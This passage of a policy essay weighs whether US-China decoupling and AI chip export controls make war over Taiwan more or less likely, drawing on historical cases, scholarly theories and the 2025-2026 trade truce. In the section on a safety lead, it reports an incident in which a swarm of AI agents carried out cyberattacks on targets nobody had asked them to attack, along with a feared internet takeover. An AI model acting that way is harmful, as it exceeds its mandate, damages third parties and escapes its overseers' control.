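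Copeland answers that Japan had been fairly moderate in the 1920s, when trade was growing, and became aggressive after the American tariffs of 1930 and the Depression closed its markets. But Richard Maass, a reviewer in McAllister and colleagues' roundtable, notes that Japanese leaders had wanted to dominate Manchuria for half a century, which makes it hard to tell fear of decline from a wish to expand. Fordham adds that assassinations had helped determine who was left to make the choice in 1941. Copeland replies that officials who wanted a deal with the United States prevailed through three rounds of negotiations that year.

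Copeland's explanation also makes Japan a weaker example of the danger of embargoes. He argues that Roosevelt kept the embargo because Japan, with its oil restored, would have attacked the Soviet Union while the Soviets were struggling to hold off Germany. He accepts Shea's point that Japan was determined to attack somewhere. If so, Japan would have gone to war even without the embargo, which changed only whom it fought and perhaps when.

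The lesson for the present is therefore only that an embargo can hasten or redirect a war that a government is already prepared to fight. Unlike Japan in 1941, China is not fighting a war of conquest, but it has never ruled out using force against Taiwan.

### What Copeland concludes about China

Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, compared China's need for Taiwanese chips with Japan's need for oil. If Beijing suspected that Washington would cut off those chips, he wrote, it might take Taiwan to avoid long-term decline. He advised the Biden administration to assure Beijing that it could keep buying the chips, though not the Dutch machines needed to make them.

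Washington did not follow this advice. It introduced the October 2022 controls less than two months later, and in November 2024 it ordered TSMC to stop supplying its most advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. China has not attacked Taiwan, which counts against the idea that losing the best AI chips is enough to provoke a war. But this is only a partial test, because China still buys large quantities of other Taiwanese chips.

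The second book, *A World Safe for Commerce*, adds that great powers try to widen the area where they can trade safely, so that rivals cannot shut them out. Copeland explains China's Belt and Road programme of overseas investment this way and does not regard it as necessarily aggressive. He also warns against worsening the trade prospects of a rival already in economic decline, according to a review for the Independent Institute, though he does not believe that China has peaked. He does not consider war inevitable. The reviewer for Air University Press, a US Air Force publisher, complained that Copeland relies heavily on American policy to keep the peace and says too little about China's share of the responsibility.

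Copeland sounded fairly optimistic on the Bloomberg podcast in July 2025. He thought China was very unlikely to attack Taiwan, because the resulting sanctions could shrink its economy by about 17 per cent. He was almost willing to bet $100 that President Trump would not decouple completely. He also supported continued restrictions on advanced chips, so he evidently thinks the United States can withhold some technology without convincing Beijing that it will lose access to trade in general.

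Copeland does not say how much a state can withhold before the other side decides to fight. He admits that nobody can measure leaders' expectations accurately at the time, and he reconstructs them from archives. That is a reasonable method for a historian, but an official drafting a chip rule cannot use it to judge whether the next restriction would lead to war.

### Whether chips resemble oil

AI chips, like oil, are more important than their price suggests. Copeland compares such goods to the petrol in a car, which is a small part of the car's weight and value, but the car will not move without it.

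The comparison is weaker on timing, because a chip cut-off would hurt China more slowly than the oil cut-off hurt Japan. Japan's oil stock shrank every time its ships put to sea. If chip sales to China stop, the processors already there will keep working for years. China would fall behind as its rivals installed better ones, which is the relative decline that worries Copeland. But its armed forces could keep operating, because most weapons use older chips that China can make itself.

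China also has better substitutes than Japan had. Japan tried to make synthetic fuel but produced far too little. Chinese companies already make AI processors, though they still depend on foreign equipment, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War* points out. Copeland stresses that making everything at home is costly and inefficient, but even an expensive alternative gives a government less reason to risk a war.

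A chip embargo is harder to enforce than an oil embargo because chips are easier to smuggle. A few crates can hold processors worth millions of dollars, whereas Japan needed fleets of tankers to import oil. Rented compute, which the November 2026 rule restricts but does not ban, also had no real equivalent in 1941. But the rule gives much discretion to the officials who review licences, and they could make it harsher than the president intended, as Acheson did with the oil embargo.

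Japan could hope to secure oil by conquering the Indies, because the oil was in the ground there. Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace*, as Brooks does, that capturing a chip factory would not solve a state's supply problem in the same way, because the factory would still depend on suppliers abroad.

This answers only one of the two reasons a state might have for fighting early. One is to seize the resource it has been denied, as Japan sought to do with oil. The other, from Powell's argument, is to fight over something already in dispute before its chances get worse. If Beijing believed that American advances in military AI would soon leave it unable to take Taiwan, it might attack sooner even if it expected to capture no working factories. But chip controls take effect over years, which gives China time to adapt. They would create this danger mainly if Chinese leaders expected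 AI to shift the military balance suddenly against China.

### What China has said and done

Chinese leaders describe American policy as containment. In March 2023 Xi Jinping said that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China. The response he proposed that week was self-reliance in science and technology.

Chen Wenling, chief economist at a government-backed think tank in Beijing, went much further in 2022, saying that China should take Taiwan and seize TSMC if Washington imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Copeland cites this remark as evidence that his scenario is not far-fetched. It shows that the idea has come up in Chinese policy circles, but Chen does not make policy, and Washington has not imposed sanctions on that scale. Chinese scholars also know Copeland's theory, which Hu (2021), a doctoral student at Peking University, presented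 to Chinese readers as an attempt to specify when interdependence leads to peace and when it leads to war.

Beijing's actions are better evidence than such statements, because a government has reason to exaggerate the danger the controls create if it wants them removed, and to keep quiet if it is planning an attack. When Washington warned companies worldwide in May 2025 that using Huawei's chips would break American export rules, China tightened its licensing of rare earth exports, according to the Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade*. Pham and Scholten note that China's latest five-year plan makes self-sufficiency in advanced chips and AI a central aim. Japan also looked for substitutes and negotiated before it attacked, but its leaders thought they had exhausted both options by late 1941, while China is still pursuing them.

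## The case that decoupling makes war less likely

Copeland argues that a state becomes dangerous when it expects others to cut it off. If so, a state that needs little from its rivals should be less dangerous. Supporters of decoupling in both Washington and Beijing build on this idea. American supporters add that a country free of Chinese suppliers could threaten China more convincingly, that chip controls hold back the Chinese armed forces, and that a lead in AI gives developers time to make it safe. These claims are independent, and some are much stronger than others.

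### Dependence and pressure

The economist Albert Hirschman described in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) how a government can use trade to control its neighbours. Its power comes from being able to stop the trade, and is greatest over partners who would struggle to find another market. In 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but these made up less than two per cent of Germany's imports. Bulgaria's government therefore had good reason not to offend Berlin. In Polachek and Xiang's model the dependent state also gets worse terms, and Hirschman worried about how bad those terms could become.

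The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that close ties also give states more to quarrel about. He noted that some of the bloodiest wars are civil wars, fought between people whose affairs are closely connected. This argument has limited force for the United States and China, because their most dangerous disputes, such as the one over Taiwan, are not about trade.

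Farrell and Newman (2019) extended Hirschman's argument from pairs of countries to networks, in a theory they call weaponized interdependence. A bank that wants to send money abroad joins the messaging service that other banks already use. Each new member makes the service more attractive to other banks, until most of the world's banks depend on one hub. Companies build such hubs for efficiency, but a government with authority over one can collect information from its traffic. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate. The government can also shut a rival out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

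To watch other countries or cut them off, a government needs suitable laws and agencies as well as a hub. The United States and its European allies could do both through SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries most messages between banks. American officials searched SWIFT's records after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. American agencies could also watch much of the world's internet traffic, but Washington had no way to make internet companies cut off another country.

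The licensing rules for AI chips give Washington the legal power to do both. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether outsiders could track its H20 chips or shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had a back door.

Threats to use a hub can themselves raise tension. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, some Western politicians proposed cutting Russian banks off from SWIFT. Farrell and Newman quote the head of the large Russian bank VTB, who said this would mean the countries were "on the verge of war".

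Farrell and Newman predict that states which fear being cut off will try to insulate themselves, as China did when it reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips after the United States barred ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from buying American parts in 2018. They do not claim that cutting ties would prevent war, but two countries that no longer share any hubs cannot threaten each other through them. However, the prospect of being cut off is what alarmed the Russian banker, and countries have to live with that prospect until they become independent. By this argument, decoupling is probably safer once it is complete than while it is under way.

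### Being able to bear the break

Morrow's point that a state makes more demands when it expects its target to give way also supports decoupling. Beijing might judge that an American president would abandon Taiwan rather than lose Chinese goods and see the stock market collapse.

Suppose Beijing would gain 50 by taking Taiwan if the United States stood aside, and would lose 100 if the United States resisted. If Beijing thinks the chance of resistance is 20 per cent, an attack is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100, or 20, so Beijing attacks. If the United States then becomes less dependent on China and Beijing raises its estimate to 50 per cent, an attack is worth minus 25, so Beijing does not.

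Eyck Freymann, a fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, has the most detailed plan for making American resistance more believable. In *On Day One*, Freymann (2024) argues that sanctions meant to force an immediate break would not serve American interests and that China would probably withstand them. In *Defending Taiwan*, Freymann (2026) explains why a threat of mutual economic ruin is much weaker than a threat of nuclear retaliation. It would require other countries to cooperate and American voters to put up with severe costs for a long time, so Beijing might expect to outlast them.

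The threat is especially weak against a quarantine, in which China would take control of Taiwan's trade on the pretence of enforcing customs rules. Private companies would probably comply, and the world economy might suffer little at first, so Washington would have to decide whether to start the economic crisis itself.

Freymann and his co-author Hugo Bromley propose "avalanche decoupling." When a crisis began, the United States would move production of critical goods out of China as fast as it could but leave other trade open. Tariffs on Chinese goods would then rise automatically on a schedule set by Congress, and more slowly for products that are hard to make elsewhere. *The Case for Avalanche Decoupling From China*, an article by the two men reposted by the speakers' agency WWSG, argues that the process would gather speed because companies that had moved their factories in response to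 the schedule would lobby against its repeal.

A new international board would give economic support to countries that stopped Chinese goods from entering the United States under false labels of origin. Members could still trade with China. Freymann and Bromley think many countries would join because the United States, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together account for 40 per cent of global demand, compared with 15 per cent for China.

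Most of the plan in *It's Time for Avalanche Decoupling* (Freymann and Bromley, 2025) is for a crisis. In peacetime, Freymann and Bromley would cut only critical dependencies, perhaps starting with drone parts, and they call decoupling in other goods strategically unwise. They also complain that recent American policy has followed a pattern of trade scare, market panic and hasty truce, which damages American credibility and shows Beijing how little disruption Washington can tolerate.

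Making the tariffs hard to repeal makes the threat more believable, but by Schelling's test, the tariffs would coerce China only if it could escape them by backing down. If China had imposed a quarantine and permanently lost its American market as a result, it would have one less reason not to invade. Congress could reduce this danger by suspending the tariffs if China withdrew, but companies would then be less certain that they needed to move.

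### Withholding compute from the Chinese armed forces

The United States can also deter an attack by making it likely to fail. Freymann thinks that an invasion of Taiwan would be the most complex military operation in history and that American forces could defeat China's today, though by increasingly thin margins. AI could shift those margins by finding ships in satellite images, guiding drones that have lost radio contact or planning the movement of supplies across the strait. Training and running such systems takes compute, which chip controls are meant to limit. If the controls slow the Chinese armed forces' use of AI, they help keep an invasion likely to fail.

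The Biden administration restricted China's access to chips partly for this reason. In late 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said it was no longer enough for the United States to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies, according to Schell, Diamond and Ellis's *Washington, Taipei, and Beijing*. Chhabra (2025), a former White House official who now works for the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important factor Washington could control to keep China from catching up in AI.

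In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. He expects this advantage to become more valuable as AI improves, because a country with more compute will be able to run more AI workers, including in its armed forces if necessary.

A national shortage of compute may not affect China's armed forces much, because Beijing can give military projects chips before commercial users such as shopping sites. Many military tasks, such as recognising a ship in drone footage, also need little compute once developers have trained a model. Export controls probably limit China's most capable models more than its everyday military uses of AI, though experts disagree about whether they limit even those models.

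By Powell's reasoning, holding China back lowers the risk of preventive war if China would otherwise overtake the United States, but raises it if China already expects to fall behind.

### A lead that buys time for safety

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a different argument for staying ahead of China. In September 2026 he called for AI companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also cited an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would let researchers greatly reduce the danger.

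According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei thinks democracies should slow AI development by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. He thinks Chinese developers would take safety risks that American companies avoid. He argues that even if nothing went wrong, a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington to protect the American lead by not selling powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China and by cracking down on smuggling and remote access. He believed these measures would widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years. In May 2026, Anthropic had suggested that a lead of 12 to 24 months was possible and would also help efforts to discuss AI safety with Chinese experts.

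This argument is mostly about accidents with AI, but it is also relevant to war. If two countries have equally advanced AI, each has a reason to put poorly tested systems into military service before the other does. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that his support for export controls did not conflict with his concern about racing, because he worried about what would happen if the United States and China were equally matched.

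In November 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent also said the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese AI models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent supported the limits on chips and remote access, but said the United States needed only to de-risk and did not want to decouple economically.

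Amodei's argument has a timing problem. He thinks the danger could arrive within a year, while the restrictions would take several years to widen the lead, so an immediate slowdown would have to rely on the lead that American companies already have. Parrack thinks the United States can slow down now and stay ahead because its real advantage is compute, rather than a research lead of a few months.

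ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the assumption that the next two years will decide the competition. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time, and that it might act against Taiwan before the lead became permanent.

Both men also have a stake in this. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei published his essay. Restrictions on Chinese developers would weaken some of Anthropic's competitors. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted a Chinese technology analyst who attacked the essay as groundless and hostile, though the Communist Party controls the newspaper.

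Anthropic has also given up possible revenue by refusing to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Bessent was defending the president's policy a few weeks before another planned summit with Xi. Both men could still be right, but their interests are a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

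### Self-reliance as protection for China

Chinese leaders argue that China would be safer if it depended less on other countries. "We must take the technology lifeline in our own hands," Xi said at a chip factory in Wuhan in June 2022. A country that makes its own chips has less reason to fight over a chip embargo than Japan had to fight over the American oil embargo in 1941.

Beijing has made about $180 billion available to Chinese chip companies, according to Schell and colleagues. But it objects when Washington tries to hold China back. China's foreign ministry called Amodei's warning fearmongering (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant who thinks Beijing's main complaint is that Washington wants to widen the gap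 between the two countries.

American officials have had a similar aim. Schell and colleagues write that three administrations considered how to disentangle the two economies, partly to reduce China's leverage in a possible conflict. Each government can therefore describe its own self-reliance as a precaution. But a country planning an attack would also build stockpiles and look for new suppliers, so each government has reason to distrust the other's preparations.

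### The Cold War comparison

The Cold War shows that hostile great powers can avoid war without much trade. Trade with the Soviet Union never exceeded about one per cent of American trade. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies ran CoCom, a committee that agreed which technologies to withhold from communist countries. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union never openly went to war with each other.

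But other countries that traded little did fight. American and Chinese armies fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953, when the two countries had little trade. China's trade with the Soviet Union collapsed in the 1960s, and their troops fought on the border in 1969. These cases show that separation is not enough to prevent war, but they do not show that it causes war, because political hostility helps explain both the lack of trade and the fighting.

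Nuclear weapons explain the pattern better. China had none during the Korean War. By 1969 both China and the Soviet Union had them, and the border fighting between them that year stayed limited. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, fear of nuclear war gave both American and Soviet leaders a strong reason to compromise. These are only a few cases, but if nuclear weapons were the main reason the rivals avoided a larger war, the Cold War provides little evidence about whether decoupling makes war less likely.

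The Cold War gives some support to the case for withholding technology. Soviet engineers fell behind in computing and copied IBM machines, while NATO relied on better electronics to offset larger Soviet forces. Western export controls, coordinated through CoCom, were probably only part of the reason for the Soviet lag, because the Soviet economy was also poor at turning research into products. The controls also sometimes failed, as in the 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied equipment that helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers.

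The Soviet Union did not start a war with the West to escape its technological decline, which is evidence against the fear that chip controls will lead China to attack early. But the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads to protect it from invasion. China has far fewer, although Freymann expects it to have about 1,500 by 2035.

The Cold War blocs never had much trade with each other to lose, so the comparison also leaves out the process of separation, which is the stage that worries Copeland.

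### A China that sanctions cannot hurt

The main objection to decoupling is that a China protected against sanctions has less to fear from using force. In the earlier example, Beijing held back because it saw an even chance of losing 100. If its preparations reduce that loss to 40, an attack is worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 40, or 5. Beijing would then attack even though it thinks the United States is just as likely to resist as before.

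China has already prepared a good deal. According to WWSG's copy of the article, it has more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves, controls on moving money abroad, and enough oil, food, minerals and chips to run its economy fairly normally for months or even years.

Russia took similar steps after Western countries imposed sanctions in 2014. It moved reserves out of dollars and built its own bank messaging system. It had about $630 billion in reserves when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Western governments then froze roughly half. The preparations may have made Vladimir Putin more willing to invade, though he also seems to have expected a quick victory.

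Supporters of decoupling reply that China would seek self-reliance whatever the United States did. Schell and colleagues trace its drive for technological independence to 2005, long before the American chip controls. If so, preserving ties would leave the United States vulnerable without keeping China dependent for long. But the ZTE ban and the later controls made that drive more urgent, so American policy has probably hastened the independence that the objection warns about.

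Sanctions are also only part of what China would risk. In the example, preparations would have to halve Beijing's expected loss before an attack became worthwhile. But the destruction of its fleet and the danger of nuclear war might account for more than half of that loss, and stockpiles would reduce neither.

Freymann also thinks China would remain vulnerable because it can stockpile imports but not foreign customers, and its export industries employ nearly 100 million people. He thinks China could survive a break with the United States alone, but not the lasting loss of both American and allied markets. This is a good reply to the objection, but it weakens the case for broad decoupling, because China can fear losing those markets only while it still sells to them.

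## The case for keeping some mutual dependence

Some officials in Washington, and scholars in both countries, want to cut only the few ties that add most to a rival's military power. They prefer this approach, called de-risking, to broad decoupling or open trade. Some also value the chokepoints each country holds over the other, because they think neither government will start an economic fight that would badly hurt its own industries.

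### The small yard and the high fence

Sullivan (2023), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, described the Biden administration's policy as "a small yard and high fence". The yard is the set of technologies the government restricts, and the height of the fence is how strictly it restricts them. Sullivan promised to limit export controls to technology that could "tilt the military balance" and noted that trade with China had set a record the year before.

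He wanted to keep most trade because he thought making everything at home was neither feasible nor desirable, but he did not claim that trade would keep the peace. In the same speech he said that economic integration had not stopped China from expanding its military ambitions or Russia from invading its neighbours. In October 2024 he said that it would be a mistake to return to the Cold War pattern of almost no trade between rivals, according to Medill on the Hill (2024), a student news service.

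Scott Bessent made a similar distinction in November 2026 when he said the United States needed only to de-risk. The two governments have proposed cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of non-strategic goods from each side, AsiaOne reported, while the chip restrictions stay.

Chen and Chen (2025), two scholars from the Intellisia Institute in Guangzhou, expect the United States and China to drift apart in frontier research and in their ideas about governing AI, but to stay connected where both need compatible systems and common standards. They recommend "selective safeguards combined with managed interdependence". They accept that the United States will protect military AI and classified data, but are less specific about what China should protect. Their essay, *Divergence without divorce*, was written for the state-owned China Daily. It blames Washington for the split and does not mention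 the rare-earth licences that Beijing had introduced four months earlier.

### How wide the yard should be

People who accept the formula disagree about what belongs inside the yard. In *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that the formula was contradictory. He wrote that the Biden administration wanted to transform the technology contest with China without upsetting the world economy, and was falling short on both.

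Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, argues that the "yard" of restricted technologies grew because officials never settled what counted as advanced. The October 2022 controls covered logic chips made with 14- or 16-nanometre processes, when the leading factories had already moved on to 7 and 5. After the October 2023 controls, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit the new limits. Officials then realised that the H20 was very good at running trained models, and in April 2025 they required a licence to export it too. Triolo, who advises companies on China for a consultancy, would restrict fewer technologies and raise the thresholds regularly as the industry advances. ITIF (2025), an American technology policy think tank, also called for a return to the small yard.

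The Asia Society, which published Triolo's essay, also published a reply arguing that the export controls are too weak rather than too broad. Like other supporters of the controls, its author thinks China would have sought self-sufficiency without them, and says they forced Chinese firms to use worse equipment at a critical time. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC reportedly gets about a third as many usable chips from its most advanced process as TSMC does from the equivalent, at a cost 40 to 50 per cent higher. The reply's author recommends checking where exported chips end up, since smugglers have evaded the current system by relabelling boxes in a rented warehouse.

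*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, calls for the United States and its allies to widen their technology controls by restricting purchases and upgrades of older lithography machines. It expects China's several hundred such machines to print millions of high-end AI chips in 2026.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. Pham and Scholten want narrow controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for removal, because broad controls push China to replace the foreign suppliers it depends on, and that dependence now gives it a reason for caution. They admit that their advice assumes the danger of war over Taiwan is spread over many years. Someone who expects the greatest danger in the next two or three years could reasonably prefer to slow China now and deal with the lost leverage later.

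### Chokepoints as a mutual deterrent

China mines more than 60 per cent of the world's rare earths and refines about 90 per cent, while the United States and its allies control the main chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026), in *Chips & tokens at the fault lines*, compare this mutual dependence to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War and call it economic mutually assured destruction. It can deter both sides even if one is weaker, as long as the weaker side can do more damage than the stronger one will accept. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the Cold War blocs traded too little to have this kind of leverage over each other.

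Natalucci and Rebucci expect several years of "unstable stability", with flare-ups that end with both sides backing down. They expect the conflict to continue but shift to subsidies, technical standards and pressure on third countries.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because the United States and China have both used economic weapons repeatedly, whereas no government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. A country could also survive a rare-earth cut-off, though it would be painful.

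Chokepoints restrain the defender as well as the attacker, which makes it harder to rely on them to prevent a war. American missile guidance systems contain rare-earth magnets, and Triolo doubts that Beijing will ever license exports for American military use. If the United States could not replace the missiles it fired in a long war over Taiwan, its dependence on Chinese magnets might encourage an attack. An American small yard would therefore need to cover some imports as well as exports, starting with those magnets.

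### The dispute of autumn 2025

The United States and China had already had one trade confrontation in the spring of 2025. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced a further 34 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, China matched it and began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. By mid-April, American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 per cent and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125 per cent. Negotiators agreed a truce in Geneva in May and extended it in August to 10 November. The United States eased restrictions on chip-design software that summer, but China kept its April licensing requirements.

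The Commerce Department reopened the dispute on 29 September with the Affiliates Rule. Until then, a company on the Entity List could often keep buying American technology through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed firms (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

On 9 October China's commerce ministry responded with its broadest export controls so far. The controls added five more rare earths, processing equipment and some battery materials. They also applied to goods made abroad that contained "even traces" of certain Chinese rare earths, according to Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025). Washington had long claimed similar authority over foreign chips made with American technology. Under China's rules, officials would also review case by case any supplies for making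 advanced chips or for developing AI with potential military uses.

The next day Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November and new controls on critical software. A commentator on Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, called the tariff "potentially decoupling".

It never took effect. Negotiators settled the outline of a deal in Malaysia in late October, and Trump and Xi agreed to it in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. In the central exchange, Washington would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year "in return for the suspension" of China's rare-earth licensing regime, Bessent said in an interview quoted by Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks.

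| Measure | After Busan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended from 10 November 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls on rare earths and battery materials | Suspended from 7 November 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| The higher tariffs of spring 2025 | Suspension extended for a year | Truce runs to 10 January 2027 |
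| China's 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended from 9 November 2025 | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| China's April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | Still in force | Still in force |
| China's 2024 ban on sales of dual-use goods to the US military | Still in force | Still in force |

The United States also halved the 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, and China promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year.

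The White House claimed more than this in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), saying China would issue general licences that amounted to removing every control it had imposed since 2023. China began issuing such licences in December, according to Trivium China's *Rare earth general licenses, soybean purchases show durability of US-China trade truce*. But the April licensing system remained in force a year later, according to *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), from the newsletter Global Rift.

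On 23 September 2026, after meeting China's vice-premier He Lifeng, Bessent announced that the truce would be extended to 10 January 2027. On 9 November, China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026), and the American extension, which covers expanded end-user controls for affiliates, took effect (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

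### Whether the truce shows restraint

Supporters of mutual dependence can point to how quickly the dispute ended. The meeting in Busan came 31 days after the Affiliates Rule. Each side had shown that it could stop supplies the other badly needed, and each then withdrew its newest measure in exchange for the other side doing the same.

If the United States alone had held the power, Natalucci and Rebucci would have expected China to give way, as Europe did over tariffs, and to retaliate only symbolically. Instead, China matched the American measures and won a suspension. They also counted how often companies mentioned each country's export restrictions in calls with investors. American restrictions dominated until late 2024, but by the end of 2025 the gap had shrunk to a few percentage points. That is good evidence that businesses had begun to fear both governments. It is weaker evidence of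 what moved Trump and Xi, who also had to consider farmers, exporters and financial markets.

Critics can interpret the same events as a failure of deterrence. Washington had known since April that China could cut off rare earths, but it still issued the Affiliates Rule during a truce. China retaliated ten days later, and Trump retaliated the day after that. The dispute also affected other countries. The Dutch government seized control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and China then blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants, which threatened car production abroad.

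The bargain was also uneven. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule after it had been in force for six weeks, while most of the October controls that China suspended had not yet taken effect. China thus got an existing restriction suspended largely by withdrawing a threat, which may encourage it to make more threats.

Events in November 2026 fit the optimistic account somewhat better. Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington released its rule on remote access to chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November China extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). Both governments may have learned from the year before. The new rule was also less sudden than the Affiliates Rule, because it gave existing data centres time to comply.

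The truce shows that the two governments will retreat from a trade fight when it hurts them, but not whether chokepoints can prevent a war, because far more is at stake over Taiwan than over a list of subsidiaries. Restraint can also let bad behaviour go unpunished. Natalucci and Rebucci note that soon after the Busan meeting, Washington dropped planned sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security over the Salt Typhoon hacking of American telephone companies.

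### How a chokepoint loses its force

A chokepoint deters the other side only while that side would struggle without the supply. Suppose Washington is considering a new restriction that it values at 40 units. If it imposes the restriction, Beijing will stop selling the United States a material, and the United States will lose 2 units a month until it has a substitute. If a substitute is five years away, the total loss is 120, so Washington holds back. If American refineries are 15 months from completion, the loss is only 30, and Washington goes ahead.

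In this example, the deterrent fails once American refineries are less than 20 months from operating, even though the United States still buys all its supplies from China. A ten-month stockpile makes it fail sooner, when the refineries are still almost 30 months away.

Threatening to use a chokepoint also makes it lose its power sooner, as the theory of weaponized interdependence predicts. A mine or refinery that could never compete with cheap Chinese supplies becomes worth building once buyers fear losing those supplies. Trump signed agreements on critical minerals with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand on the same trip that produced the Busan truce. Triolo expects the United States to spend hundreds of billions of dollars over many years to replace part of the Chinese supply chain.

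China is doing the same with chips. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that Beijing can also limit orders, for example by letting a company import American chips only if it also buys Chinese ones. Each order that goes to Huawei instead of Nvidia slightly weakens Washington's ability to threaten to cut off supply.

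Natalucci and Rebucci cite estimates that the United States is at least five years from meaningful independence in rare-earth processing, and that China is five to ten years from making its own chip-design software and the most advanced lithography machines. These are rough guesses, but the United States could plausibly become independent first, because refining is one stage of an industry, whereas China has to replace optics, software, chemicals and machines from several countries.

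If so, China's leverage is shrinking faster than America's, and Powell's argument about declining states also applies to trade. Beijing would have a reason to use its rare earths to win concessions soon, and Washington would have a reason to keep renewing short truces until American refineries are ready. Bessent said in September that the two sides were exploring a bigger deal. Any such deal would have to hold after one side no longer needed the other's supplies, and neither can easily promise that it would.

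## What statistical studies find about trade and war

The Agadir crisis, Japan's oil and the truce of autumn 2025 are single cases, and people can find a case to support almost any view of trade and war. For several decades, political scientists and economists have looked for broader evidence by comparing thousands of pairs of countries over many years. Most find that countries that trade more with each other fight each other less. They disagree about how much less and whether trade is the cause, and very little of their evidence comes from pairs like the United States and China.

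### How the studies work

Statistical studies usually treat a pair of states in a single year, such as India and Pakistan in 1965, as one observation. Researchers record whether the two had a militarised dispute that year and how much they traded, then estimate how the chance of a dispute changes with trade, with other conditions held constant.

Most studies take their data on disputes from the Correlates of War project, an academic database that grades each dispute from 1 to 5. Level 2 is a threat of force, level 3 a display of force such as moving troops or ships, level 4 a use of force such as a blockade, and level 5 a war with at least 1,000 military deaths. States have fought fewer than 100 wars with one another since 1815, which is too few for reliable estimates, so researchers commonly count all disputes at level 3 or above.

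Studies usually measure trade between two countries as a share of each country's GDP. Some researchers use the lower of the two shares, because the government that depends less on the trade is freer to use force. In 2024 trade in goods between the United States and China came to about 2 per cent of American GDP and 3 per cent of Chinese GDP, so they would use about 2 per cent for that pair.

Researchers also control for distance, shared borders, alliances, relative power and democracy, since these can affect both trade and fighting. Neighbours trade a lot and also have borders to fight over, so a study that ignores distance can make trade look like a cause of war.

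Disputes are rare, so a large percentage change in risk can be a small absolute change. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) covers 536,381 observations between 1950 and 2000, of which 2,390, or 0.45 per cent, had a dispute at level 3 or above. If more trade cut that risk by 30 per cent, an average pair of countries would go from about 45 disputes in 10,000 years to about 31.

### Whether trade goes with peace

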